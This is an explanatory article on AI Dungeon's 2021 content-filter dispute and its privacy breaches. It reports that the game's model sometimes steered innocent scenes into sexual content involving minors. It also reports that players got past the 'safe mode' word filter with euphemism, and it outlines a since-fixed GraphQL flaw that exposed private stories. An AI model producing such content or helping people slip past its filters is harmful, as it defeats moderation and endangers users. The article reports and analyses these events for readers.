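# r/AIDungeon and the 2021 revolt over AI Dungeon's content filter and players' privacy

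## What was AI Dungeon, and why did its AI write sexual content?

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player writes a story together with a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. Nick Walton released the game in December 2019 and co-founded Latitude, the Utah startup that runs it. Players gathered on r/AIDungeon, the game's official community on the discussion site Reddit, and on the chat service Discord. The models came from OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco. In April 2021, after OpenAI objected to sexual stories involving minors, Latitude switched on a content filter without telling its players, and much of the community turned against the company. The game's sexual content was already well known by then, because players had been posting about it since the first week.

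### How the game works

A player first picks a setting. In August 2020 the choices were fantasy, mystery, apocalyptic, zombies and cyberpunk, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). The game supplies a few opening lines, the player types what the character does next, and the model continues from there. Players aren't limited to a menu of moves, and the story has no ending. In an interview with the magazine Utah Business, Walton gave the example of a player who hands a dragon a pastry and then opens a bakery with the dragon. Each story is called an adventure, and each turn, whether the player's or the model's, is called an action.

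Each time the player submits an action, the game sends the model a block of recent text, and the model continues it. There is no simulated world behind the text that tracks who is in the room or what the hero is carrying. In *Here Be Dragons*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Walton says that the block in the early version held the opening description and the previous ten prompts. The model no longer receives older text unless the player saves it with a "remember" command, which adds the saved sentence to every request.

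Players can also refuse what the model gives them. Hua and Raley (2023), in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, read the open-source code of an early version and found that quite simple code around the model makes this possible. "Revert" returns to an earlier point in the story, and "Alter" lets the player rewrite the model's last passage by hand. (Latitude later added a button that asks for a fresh attempt.) The same code tidied the model's prose by cutting off unfinished sentences and turning the narration into the second person. It also replaced any word on a list of 114 profanities with asterisks, unless the player switched the censoring off. This was plain find-and-replace, which could not detect what a scene was about.

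### From a hackathon to OpenAI's servers

Walton built the first version at a hackathon in spring 2019, while he was a student at Brigham Young University. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a computer to act as the dungeon master, the person who decides what happens when a player tries something odd. He generated the text with a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Computing costs restricted players to options the model had generated, according to mxdwn Games' *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game*, and the prose was close to gibberish. A few thousand people tried it.

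In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton fine-tuned it, training it further on a small set of chosen texts, and replaced the menu with an empty text box. He put the new version online on 5 December. It first ran on Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines, and each new session copied about five gigabytes of model data, which cost 30 or 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, according to the *2019* chapter of Aaron Reed's history *50 Years of Text Games*, and Walton took the game down. Within days he and some fans had moved the files to a peer-to-peer network, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could download the model and run it at home. About 100,000 people played in the first week, and more than a million had played by February 2020. Walton founded Latitude with his brother Alan to build a commercial version.

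It is hard to say how many of those people stayed. In August 2020, Walton told Publishers Weekly that the game had more than one million monthly users and 18.5 million adventures. In spring 2021, OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Twenty thousand players a day is at most 600,000 different people a month, so either the audience had shrunk or the two companies were counting differently.

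OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Customers could not download it, so they sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API and paid for the continuation it returned. In July 2020, Walton announced on the AI Dungeon blog that premium subscribers could now play with Dragon, a GPT-3 model that Latitude had spent several weeks preparing with OpenAI and had fine-tuned on "AI Dungeon data". The free model, Griffin, moved to a smaller version of GPT-3. Players were delighted with Dragon, which could keep a plot coherent over hundreds of actions.

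The move also changed who controlled the game. Once someone had downloaded GPT-2, OpenAI could not read what they typed into it, change how it wrote, or take it back. OpenAI could do all of this with GPT-3, because the model stayed on its machines and the text passed through them. OpenAI told Wired in 2021 that a new monitoring system had revealed the stories about children. In *OpenAI and Filters*, AI Dungeon's 2023 apology, Latitude wrote of the spring of 2021 that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

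Access to OpenAI's GPT-3 was hard to get in 2020, and curious people had begun using the game to test it. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that Latitude used GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API".

Within weeks, players learned that OpenAI could alter the model. At the end of July 2020, a player called PurdSurv started a thread on r/AIDungeon about a sudden drop in the quality of Dragon's writing, and dozens of comments followed. One player complained that he would go to visit the king and find that he had become the king. He then ran five standard scenarios as a rough test, and in four of them the game killed his character within three actions. Others reported that Griffin had got worse too, and someone who had subscribed a day or two earlier decided to hold off on renewing. Another player, who had just begun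 a free trial, noticed nothing wrong, and impressions of a bad week are weak evidence when a system is this random. But Walton replied in the thread that the cause looked like "an engine change that OpenAI did", and Latitude's patch notes then confirmed that a change on OpenAI's side had accidentally reduced the quality. Latitude could report the fault and wait for it to be fixed. Some days later players found the stories improving, though one still got out-of-place details, such as gunmen chasing his knight.

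### The forum

That thread is a fair sample of r/AIDungeon at the time. The forum had begun on 6 December 2019, the day after the game's release, without Walton's knowledge. In 2020 it had about 31,000 members, and in May of that year it was roughly as large as the forum for Joe Biden's presidential campaign. Most of the popular posts were screenshots of play, and members tried to outdo one another in strangeness. In other posts, people who had never trained a model worked out together how the game handled names, memory and randomness, and which settings kept a plot on course. A list of frequently asked questions was at the top of the page.

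Developers took part in the subreddit under their own names. Walton's account carried a "Developer" label, and his short reply to PurdSurv drew more upvotes than anything else in the thread. One player answered him that he would "wait till the end of time" for the fix. Players were used to hearing from the developers, often within hours, which helps explain their reaction to the silence of April 2021. In 2023, when Latitude changed the default free model, its *Playing AI Dungeon* still invited comments on Discord and Reddit. By 2026, Latitude's help page *Can I be part of the AI Dungeon community* sent players to Discord and listed four other social networks, but not Reddit.

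Sex was a regular subject. In 2021, Utah Business found the subreddit full of screenshots of explicit scenes, and both the Reddit and Discord communities had set aside channels for adult material.

### Where the sexual content came from

AI Dungeon's AI wrote sexual content partly because of the text OpenAI used to train its models. For GPT-2, the company collected about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up; for GPT-3, it used far more. Text on that scale includes a good deal of erotica, and a model trained on it learns the statistical patterns of erotica along with the rest, without separately learning which passages belong in a children's adventure. Wired mentions players who tried to travel by mounting a dragon and got a sexual scene, presumably because "mount" appears in both adventure stories and erotica. The problem wasn't limited to Latitude's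 game. Suchin Gururangan, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Wired that he and colleagues had prompted five language models with text from the web in a study and got toxic output from all of them, though toxicity in that sense is broader than sexual content.

Walton's fine-tuning added a second source, about 30 megabytes of interactive stories scraped from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching fiction. That is less than a thousandth of GPT-2's original training data, but fine-tuning comes last and is meant to pull the model towards the new texts. Writers at ChooseYourStory, some of them already angry that their work had turned up in a public code repository, noticed that their characters' names kept appearing in AI Dungeon stories, which suggests that themes could have carried over too.

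Latitude eventually conceded as much in its 2023 apology, writing that community members had discovered "unsafe data" in the fine-tuning set and that it should have screened the material before using it. The company removed the offending texts and trained a new model. It then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, and the game kept producing such scenes, in some cases for players whom Latitude then banned over text they had not written. This is the closest thing to an experiment that anyone has reported, and it suggests that the web text was enough by itself to cause the problem. The evidence is limited, though, because Latitude gave no figures and had by then parted with OpenAI as its main supplier, so it had little reason to play down OpenAI's share of the blame.

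Many players also wanted sexual content. Latitude permitted NSFW ("not safe for work") stories between adults, and players could create any world and characters they liked. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* counts this freedom among the game's attractions. Some players belonged to a writing group devoted to adult themes. One veteran told Wired that Dragon was noticeably more inventive at sex, as at everything else. Adventures stayed private unless players chose to share them, so players could try sexual stories with little embarrassment. Latitude would not tell Wired how many adventures were sexual, but outside estimates range from about a third to roughly half, based on stories that a security flaw exposed in April 2021.

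The game's design makes it hard to say which of these was to blame for any given story. Any text the player keeps goes back to the model with the next request. A suggestive line, whoever wrote it, makes another one more likely, and after a few turns the recent text may contain little else. This happened to the Utah Business reporter on her first try, when she switched off the content restrictions and her story about a princess saving a kingdom turned graphic. She judged that the AI wrote most of the explicit text, even where a player had prompted it. That seems right by word count, but it doesn't show whether the player or the AI started it, and a filter that checks only the finished passage can't detect that either.

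### Moderation before April 2021

Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton wrote on r/AIDungeon that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on filters. Over the following months, Wired reports, players noticed that the game would sometimes bring children into sexual scenes. They posted public warnings about it.

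Latitude's main response was "safe mode", which blocked AI suggestions containing certain words. By early 2021 it was on by default, but any player could turn it off. Even with safe mode on, the model could still write erotica using metaphor and euphemism, which some players found better. In 2020 Latitude also briefly tested a filter that changed the word "rape" to "respect". Before 2021, staff already banned players when they learned that those players had produced sexual content involving children, but Latitude had no systematic way to enforce the rule against it.

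OpenAI had a blunt version of such a system. It required most GPT-3 customers to run its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. Wired does not give the reason, but Latitude later described the filters as too strict for an adventure game, since they ruled out sex and even fantasy violence. Latitude's users therefore had more freedom with GPT-3 than any other customer's users, while OpenAI was using Latitude as a showcase in its marketing.

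In February 2021 Walton still described explicit content as a matter of choice for players. He told Utah Business that it was "not something we expected" and that Latitude was looking for ways to constrain the AI, but did not intend to police what people did in their own stories. He said that developers of traditional games start from nothing and add each possibility, whereas with AI everything is possible at the start and developers have to work out what to remove.

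In its 2023 account, Latitude says it first learned in "early 2021" that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. That may be accurate for published stories, but as a history of the problem it is too kind to the company, whose own forum had carried reports of such scenes since the game's first months.

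## What did the April 2021 filter do, and why did players revolt?

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the filter came about. OpenAI told Wired that its monitoring system detected the sexual stories involving children in April 2021 and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement that moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, "but not this one". In AI Dungeon's 2023 apology, Latitude says that it became aware of the published stories and opened the talks with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, and Latitude had to choose at short notice between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's stricter ones. Latitude hurriedly built its own.

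Both accounts could be true, since Latitude may have raised some published stories with OpenAI early in the year, before OpenAI's monitoring found more in April. But the evidence from the time fits OpenAI's version better. In Wired's May 2021 article, a Latitude spokesperson describes "necessary changes" after OpenAI's warning, and the article doesn't mention Latitude going to OpenAI first.

The companies were also looking at different text. Latitude's account concerns stories that players had published, while OpenAI was watching what its model received and wrote, which presumably included private adventures. If OpenAI objected to its model writing this material at all, even in private adventures, filtering only published stories would not have been enough.

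### Three days in April

On Monday, 26 April, Latitude began testing the filter without announcing it. Some NSFW stories stopped with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", according to Utah Business. Players soon worked out that this happened in stories depicting minors or bestiality, but they had no official explanation and began to speculate about censorship and privacy. Latitude had often changed the game without notice, but it admitted a day later that this change had surprised even the platform's moderators.

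That admission came in a blog post on 27 April. The AI news site ActuIA quotes its opening words, "Yesterday, we released a test system", which date the test to 26 April. Latitude defined the forbidden content as sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors. It promised to keep supporting other NSFW material, such as "consensual adult content, violence, and profanity". Screen Rant (2021) quotes another passage, in which Latitude declared both "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors and a commitment to "freedom of thought and expression".

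Latitude wrote only briefly about private stories in the post, explaining that an automated system detected inappropriate content and that the company reviewed whatever was flagged to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. ActuIA took this to mean that staff could access only flagged content. Players were less sure, and the technology site TechSpot reproduces a tweet of 28 April asking Latitude whether it was reading unshared private stories.

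Latitude said in a clarification on Discord, quoted by Vice, that if a flag was correct, its staff could also look at the player's other stories. A security researcher called AetherDevSecOps dated the developers' statement on flagged input to 28 April. The researcher's report survives as a repost, Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021).

### From a flag to a ban

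Put together, Latitude's statements describe this procedure:

1. An automated system checks the text of an adventure, whether or not the player has published it. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude meant it to stop players from steering the AI towards forbidden content and to stop the AI from writing it.
2. If the system flags the text, the player gets an error or warning message instead of the next passage.
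3. A Latitude employee may then read the flagged story. Walton told Vice that a developer did this, to check that the automated system was accurate.
4. If the flag looks wrong, the employee stops reading. If it looks right, the employee "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use.
5. Latitude may ban the player.

Step 4 therefore gave a wrongly flagged player little protection, because an employee had to read some of the player's private story to find out that the flag was wrong. The software also banned some players without human review. Latitude writes in the AI Dungeon apology that the first version of the filters used "algorithmic banning", which led it to ban some players by mistake.

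The moderators who read players' text were Latitude's own staff. In a later AI Dungeon help page, *Taskup Data Incident*, the company denies ever using a contractor for moderation.

Latitude's explanation of why anyone had to read the stories changed. Its April 2021 blog post gave the three purposes above. In 2023 the company wrote that it had been "required to manually moderate player stories" to stay compliant with OpenAI. If that is accurate, players spent the spring arguing with Latitude over a practice it couldn't drop without OpenAI's consent.

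### Why it misfired

The filter's famous error was to flag mentions of an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot gives the sentence as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and if that is close to what players typed, the wording probably caused the error. "8-year-old" usually describes a child, and "turn on" can be sexual, so a program that looks for the two kinds of phrase near each other would flag the sentence even though it is about a computer.

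This is a reconstruction from outside Latitude, but it fits what others wrote about the filter. Techdirt describes a blocklist and keyword searches, and Latitude later called it "a simple filter solution". The reconstruction also fits some of the filter's other errors. A player called Kagamirin02 showed Vice a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter had flagged right after a swear word. In another of Kagamirin02's stories, the main character was a mother, and the filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. A hug is physical contact with a child, and only the rest of the scene shows that it's harmless. One Reddit user got a flag for asking about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy", which isn't a sexual phrase, though an earlier line may have contributed to the flag.

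The filter also missed passages it should have caught. Vice found screenshots of some on r/AIDungeon, and a player complained on Twitter on 1 May that the AI was still producing the forbidden content. So players who supported the ban also had reason to be annoyed.

Accounts differ on how common the false positives were. Latitude admits in the AI Dungeon apology that they made it hard even for players who understood the policy to write stories. Screen Rant reported after some tests that the system mostly worked and that false flags "seem to be the exception".

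Both could be right. According to the report that Symmetrical Data Security reposted, adventures created over four days in April 2021 contained about 12 million actions by players and the AI combined, or about 3 million a day. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, a rate assumed here for easy arithmetic, there would be 3,000 wrong flags a day. A reviewer who tried the game for 200 actions would probably see none, while r/AIDungeon would have thousands of new examples every day.

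Latitude had 20 employees at the time, according to Vice. If checking a flag took one minute, 3,000 wrong flags a day would take 50 hours to check, a full working day for more than six people. If one action in 10,000 really broke the rules and the filter caught every one, it would also raise 300 correct flags a day, so ten out of eleven flagged passages would be harmless. The true volume was probably higher, because the count leaves out play in older adventures.

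Walton told Vice that moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service. "Very few" may well be fair as a share of all play, since 3,000 in 3 million is one in a thousand. But someone had to look at a story before Latitude could know whether it violated the terms.

### The revolt

Players began posting memes and angry messages on r/AIDungeon, Twitter and Discord almost at once. Some announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Others left bad reviews on app stores and search engines, and the game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 and was still falling when Utah Business reported on it. Discussion on an unofficial Discord server grew so heavy that its moderators effectively shut it down to get some sleep. More than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a planned rival, within a few days.

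These figures show that many players were furious, but not what share of players were. People can deliberately lower a rating whether or not most players agree with them, and Wired wrote only of "claims" of cancelled subscriptions. Utah Business also found many users who understood the change, though it thought that more did not.

Latitude's silence made things worse. Its staff answered questions from Vice and Wired in the first ten days, but three weeks after the blog post, Utah Business found that the company had done nothing to address the community's concerns.

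### What the players objected to

Few of the players quoted in news reports defended the forbidden content. They had other objections, and Latitude had better answers to some than to others.

Walton quickly admitted to Vice that the flags on Kagamirin02's stories were mistakes, and said Latitude was improving the system and would let players report false positives. Two years later the company wrote that players had been "justifiably upset".

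Others feared that the filter would come to block more content. On the day of the test, a Discord user called Wolfe#7442 wrote that a ban on underage content "might be perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but that the company would extend its enforcement arbitrarily over time. There was already some evidence for this, since players had found the filter blocking stories about bestiality, which is missing from the definition that Utah Business quotes from the next day's post. Latitude promised to keep supporting other adult content, but it could not guarantee that. By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, which Latitude had tried to avoid by building its own. When the companies reached a new agreement in August, Latitude's announcement, which Techdirt quotes, referred to players "being blocked from playing" when they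 triggered OpenAI's filter, and to filters broader than Latitude's own policies.

The 1 May tweet also asked how the filter would "actually protect any real person". Altman's objection, that "This is not the future for AI that any of us want", was a judgement about what OpenAI's models should be for, not a claim that the filter would protect real people. Latitude had made this distinction less clear by describing the forbidden stories as "child sexual abuse material", a term that usually refers to images of real children.

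The US federal definition of child pornography, in section 2256 of title 18 of the US Code, covers only a "visual depiction", so a story without pictures falls outside it. Such a story can still be illegal if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that words alone can meet this test. In *United States v. McCoy*, a federal court in Georgia convicted a man over text-only stories about the sexual abuse of children, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2015.

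*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects possessing obscene material at home, but sending it across state lines isn't protected. It's hard to predict how a court would treat a private story that passes between a player and a company's servers. These constitutional protections restrict only the government, so Latitude and OpenAI were free to refuse text that the law allows.

Some players said they had lost something that helped them. One man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies his wife did not share, and that he would not be unfaithful to her. CabbieCat, a Reddit user who had experienced sexual assault as a child, used it to work through those experiences and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at any moment. Both accounts are self-reports, not clinical evidence. CabbieCat's case is the hardest for the filter because someone writing about their own abuse will use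 many of the words it was built to catch. Telling such writing apart from the forbidden content would take a careful human reader, which is what these players wanted least. CabbieCat did not believe that Latitude had made the change to protect victims, and suspected that it wanted to shed the game's pornographic reputation. Walton replied to Vice in general terms, saying that every technology company was dealing with the tension between user freedom and community safety.

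Players also objected to bans for text that the AI had written. Screen Rant reports complaints that, even after the filter arrived, the AI still made innocent scenes with child characters sexual without prompting. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study described how the system could ban a player for submitting an AI-generated passage to get the next one. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Latitude's later admission of such bans.

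Privacy was the most common objection. A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the AI, including poetry and *Twilight Zone* parodies, told Wired that the community felt "betrayed" that Latitude would read private fiction. Mimi accepted that the company had to police public content. In the report that Symmetrical Data Security reposted, AetherDevSecOps wrote that players who used to write freely now had to check every input in their heads before sending it. CabbieCat compared the change to learning that there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

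Latitude eventually accepted this argument and stopped reading players' private stories in August 2021. In April, however, the stories had been less private than the Discord clarification suggested. AetherDevSecOps's report, published the same day as the clarification, showed that outsiders could also have read them until about a week earlier.

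## How were players' private stories exposed?

Outsiders got hold of AI Dungeon's unpublished stories three times. In April 2021, a security researcher copied hundreds of thousands of them through a flaw in Latitude's API. In May, a contractor labelling data for one of OpenAI's suppliers posted excerpts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In August 2022, intruders opened an old backup file in Latitude's cloud storage. Latitude notes on a help page, *2021 API Vulnerability*, that people often mistake the April and May incidents for a single one.

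### The voting flaw

AetherDevSecOps found the flaw on 18 April 2021, spent several hours copying stories, and told Latitude on 19 April. The researcher's report, which Symmetrical Data Security reposted, came out on 28 April, after Latitude had fixed the flaw.

The vulnerability was in the function for voting on a story. When a player voted, the app sent Latitude's server the story's number, its type (adventure, scenario, post or comment) and the vote. The server sent the item back, presumably so the app could show the new total. Showing the total required only two identifiers, the number of upvotes and the player's own vote.

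But Latitude had built its API with GraphQL, a query language in which the app specifies which details the server should return. Because one voting function handled four kinds of item, GraphQL let the app request extra details if the item was an adventure, which could include the title, the author's username and the text of every action. GraphQL allows this by design, and it is harmless if the server first checks that the user has a right to see the item. Latitude's server evidently didn't check, so voting on someone else's unpublished adventure could return the whole adventure.

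The functions for saving, commenting and sending feedback had the same or a similar weakness. Latitude switched off about half a dozen functions to fix it. Players could no longer upvote or comment, and any feedback they typed disappeared without a clear warning. The researcher wrote, "Now you know why voting is disabled on the site!", which suggests that Latitude had not told players the reason.

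An outsider needed a story's number to exploit the flaw, and Latitude had numbered the stories in order, so anyone could reach all of them by counting up from 1. The numbers went up to about 72.5 million, and the researcher estimated there were roughly 50 million adventures, some dating back to 16 December 2019. Each story also had a long random identifier that nobody could have guessed. AetherDevSecOps considered the sequential numbers "by far the biggest issue", because without them an outsider would have needed a second flaw to find the private stories.

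Latitude also set no reasonable limit on how fast anyone could send votes. AetherDevSecOps sent about 1,000 requests a minute, and at that speed the 424,000 requests in the report take about seven hours. At one story per request, copying 50 million adventures would take about five weeks, or about seven weeks if someone had to try every number up to 72.5 million.

The researcher suggested a limit of 500 votes an hour. At that rate, the same 424,000 requests would have taken 35 days, and copying the whole collection would have taken more than eleven years. But an attacker who rented a hundred machines, each keeping to the limit, could send 50,000 requests an hour and copy the collection in six weeks, so AetherDevSecOps also wanted an alarm that would page a developer if votes arrived at a hundred times the normal rate.

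Latitude had no such alarm in April 2021, which weakens its later assurance that "to our knowledge" only the researcher used the flaw to get at data. AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw once before, and it came back after Latitude fixed it. Neither side has said how long it was open either time, and Latitude hasn't described the records it checked. There is no evidence that anyone else copied stories, but it isn't clear that Latitude would have noticed.

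### What the copied stories contained

AetherDevSecOps collected all 343,000 adventures created from 15 to 18 April. The researcher then dropped multiplayer games, copies of other adventures, and anything beyond a user's fifth adventure, which left 188,000. The analysis covered only the 3.9 million actions that players had typed in those adventures, about 21 per adventure, and excluded the opening prompts and the AI's writing.

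The researcher then searched these actions for words on a list. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had used a word that has only a sexual meaning, and as NSFW if it contained either such a word or one that can be innocent but often isn't. By this method, 46.3% of the adventures were NSFW and 31.4% were explicit. AetherDevSecOps, who had not expected these results, called them "insane numbers".

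AetherDevSecOps also described both percentages as lower bounds because the word lists were not exhaustive. But the percentages could also be too high, since a single ambiguous word among 21 actions put the whole adventure in the NSFW group. Ignoring the AI's text had the opposite effect, because an adventure counted as clean if the AI turned a scene explicit while the player typed neutral replies. The researcher deleted the stories after counting, so nobody can measure either error. The 31.4% figure is the more reliable of the two because the words behind it have only one meaning.

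Vice began its article by reporting that "roughly half of the game's content is porn", which counts every match on the looser list as pornography. Further down, the article gives the explicit share as a third. Wired was more careful, writing that 31 percent of the sample contained words suggesting the adventures were explicit.

Even a perfect count would cover only new adventures from four days, including a weekend. It would leave out players who spent those days continuing older stories, and it would count a story abandoned after two actions the same as one with two hundred.

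The researcher also treated a share of adventures as a share of players, writing that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with NSFW stories. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose one player starts five sexual adventures and five other players start one ordinary adventure each. Half of the adventures are then sexual, but only one player in six wrote them. If instead every player starts five adventures and makes two of them sexual, the share of adventures is 40% and the share of players is 100%. The limit of five adventures per user stopped a few prolific players from dominating the sample. It also means that the 188,000 adventures came from at least 37,600 players, but it doesn't show how many of them wrote the sexual ones.

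The word lists had no category for sexual content involving minors, so the analysis does not show how common the forbidden stories were. It did show how sensitive the collection was as a whole. AetherDevSecOps said stealing it would offer the same opportunities for blackmail as hacking an adult website. The comparison seems fair, since each story came with a username and many people use the same name on several sites.

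### Publication as "leverage"

AetherDevSecOps wrote, "I am using this report as leverage." Latitude had fixed the flaw after a first, private warning, but the fix did not last, and the researcher had concluded that "simply reporting the issue was a mistake". If players also knew about the flaw, Latitude would have a stronger reason to keep it from returning.

There is a good case for the decision to publish. Latitude had already closed the hole, so the report did not hand anyone a working method. AetherDevSecOps released no stories, only a table of short phrases with the number of adventures in which players had typed them, and left out any phrase found in fewer than ten. ("You summon a demon" appeared in 129.)

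Latitude had also turned off a feature that let anyone list all the API's functions, and it was planning more automated tests and more penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researcher's report listed these changes, so Latitude had agreed to them before publication. It may have acted because of the private warning alone, or because it expected the report.

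The copying is harder to defend. A few stories, ideally from the researcher's own account, would have proved that the flaw existed. AetherDevSecOps argued that words alone couldn't convey how serious the flaw was, and copied 343,000 adventures from people who had not agreed to this. Those people have only the researcher's word that the copies were deleted, and Latitude also reports the deletion only as the researcher's claim. AetherDevSecOps acknowledged that it was awkward to criticise Latitude's manual review in a report about a data breach, but claimed to have shown more respect for users' data than the developers had.

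Latitude issued its formal notice nearly six months after the breach, according to Gizmodo Australia (2021). The company confirmed that the researcher had obtained unpublished adventures, scenarios, posts and comments with the associated usernames, but no passwords or email addresses. The data also included dates, tags, invitation codes for multiplayer games, and whether a story was marked NSFW. Latitude promised to email the affected players within a day. It explained the delay by saying it had reviewed the data extensively with outside specialists to work out whose stories were involved.

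Latitude has since admitted that it "took too long to disclose the incident", and adds in its help page on the flaw that the researcher went public as a result. That doesn't fit the dates or the report. AetherDevSecOps published nine days after alerting the company, and gave the flaw's return as the reason, not Latitude's silence. Even after a review of several months, Latitude also dates the researcher's access to 15–19 April, although AetherDevSecOps reports finding the flaw on 18 April. The copied stories dated from 15 April onwards, so Latitude may have confused when players wrote them with when someone read them.

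### The excerpts on 4chan

On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan. Almost everything known about the leak comes from Latitude's page on it in the AI Dungeon guidebook. Latitude traced the excerpts to a company called Taskup and asked OpenAI whether it knew of the company. OpenAI replied that its data-labelling vendor was using Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible.

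The text had therefore passed from the player to Latitude, then to OpenAI, and then through the vendor to Taskup's contractor. The contractor's job was to label passages for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual text involving children. Developers train such a detector on examples that people have read and sorted. Billy Perrigo of Time magazine, quoted by the website FlowingData, later reported that OpenAI had outsourced similar work for ChatGPT's safety system. His account makes the arrangement plausible but doesn't confirm what happened at Taskup.

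Latitude says that OpenAI shared the AI Dungeon text "without our knowledge or permission". OpenAI does not appear to have given its own account publicly. Latitude had reason to blame someone else, and it doesn't quote its contract with OpenAI, which would show whether OpenAI needed permission to pass samples to a vendor. But Latitude's claim that it didn't know is believable, because it had to investigate to find out where the excerpts came from and then ask OpenAI who Taskup was.

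This leak was far smaller than the April copying, but it was worse in one respect because anyone on 4chan could read the excerpts. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude, which collected no personal details except email addresses, said the player may have typed real names and places into the story. No one published that information. Still, the claim shows why removing usernames doesn't make private fiction anonymous, since players can put anything they like into it.

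Latitude was slow to tell players about this leak too, and later called the delay a mistake. Its lawyers had advised it to wait until it had reported the leak to all the authorities under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR doesn't require companies to notify the authorities first. Article 33 gives companies 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator, and Article 34 separately requires them to tell the people affected "without undue delay" when the risk to them is high. Latitude also says OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time and took longer than Latitude wanted.

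Latitude's silence helps explain why players treated the two incidents as one. They had read in late April that someone had copied several hundred thousand private stories, and a month later private stories turned up on 4chan. Latitude was still months away from issuing a formal notice about the first incident and wasn't ready to explain the second. A player could reasonably have assumed the excerpts came from the researcher's collection.

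Companies still pay contractors to read what people write to an AI. In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots, which Smith (2025) summarises for Fortune in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Users gave the chatbots their names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some sent explicit photos. The workers said such details were left visible more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but said those on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, in line with its published policies.

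The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes the case in Smith's article as an incident because the contractors' access itself compromised users' privacy. Smith doesn't describe any contractor posting a conversation online. By the OECD entry's standard, players' privacy had already been compromised when the Taskup contractor received their stories, before any reached 4chan. It was also publicly known by 2021 that contractors could access private user data. Smith points out that the Guardian had reported in 2019 that Apple contractors regularly heard sensitive Siri recordings.

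### The backup file

The third incident began on 15 August 2022, when intruders replaced images on AI Dungeon's home page. They used a key they had found through an unsecured connection that Latitude had set up. According to Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, the first alerts reached its team at 9:50 p.m., and the company immediately told players on Discord and Reddit. Within 30 minutes it had closed the gap and changed all its system credentials.

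The same key had also given the intruders access to a backup file of requests to the AI model. Latitude believes they got 54 minutes of requests, from the evening of 13 December 2021 (UTC). The file contained what players' games had sent to the model, the model's replies, and an anonymous user number. Latitude contacted the intruders, who apologised and said they had deleted the data, and it found that its logs matched their account. It promised to email every player whose text the intruders might have seen.

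Latitude cites this response as proof that it had changed how it handles such incidents. The response was much faster than in 2021, and Walton answered players' questions on Discord. But this incident was also an easier test, because Latitude could hardly have kept quiet about it for months. Anyone who visited the home page could see that something was wrong, and several players had messaged the company on Discord before its own team noticed.

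In the discussion with Walton, players were mainly upset that Latitude had stored the requests at all. The company deleted the old logs and stopped keeping such data unless a player opts in. It also said it would consider end-to-end encryption, with a key that only the player holds. Latitude now encrypts stories, but it explains in its guidebook that the AI can't process encrypted text, so readable passages still have to go to the model.

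## How was the dispute settled, and what changed afterwards?

Latitude and OpenAI reached a new agreement in mid-August 2021, about three and a half months after the filter appeared. Until then, players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue playing. Under the agreement, Latitude sent such text to its own AI models, which wrote the next passage in place of GPT-3. Latitude also stopped reading players' private stories that month. Over the next two years, it changed its main AI supplier and stopped punishing players for what they wrote in private.

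### The August 2021 agreement

OpenAI's filter covered far more than the content that had started the dispute. In the announcement, which Techdirt quotes, Latitude promised "fewer incorrect flags". If OpenAI's filter rejected a sword fight, for example, the fight could now continue on Latitude's model. Latitude still prohibited sexual content involving minors, whichever model wrote it.

The agreement made the mistakes of OpenAI's filter less disruptive, because a player whose harmless text triggered it now had a longer wait instead of a blocked story. Latitude did not claim that the filter had become more accurate. It acknowledged that its own models were slower. Their prose was probably weaker too, since no model that Latitude could run itself in 2021 was close to GPT-3 in size.

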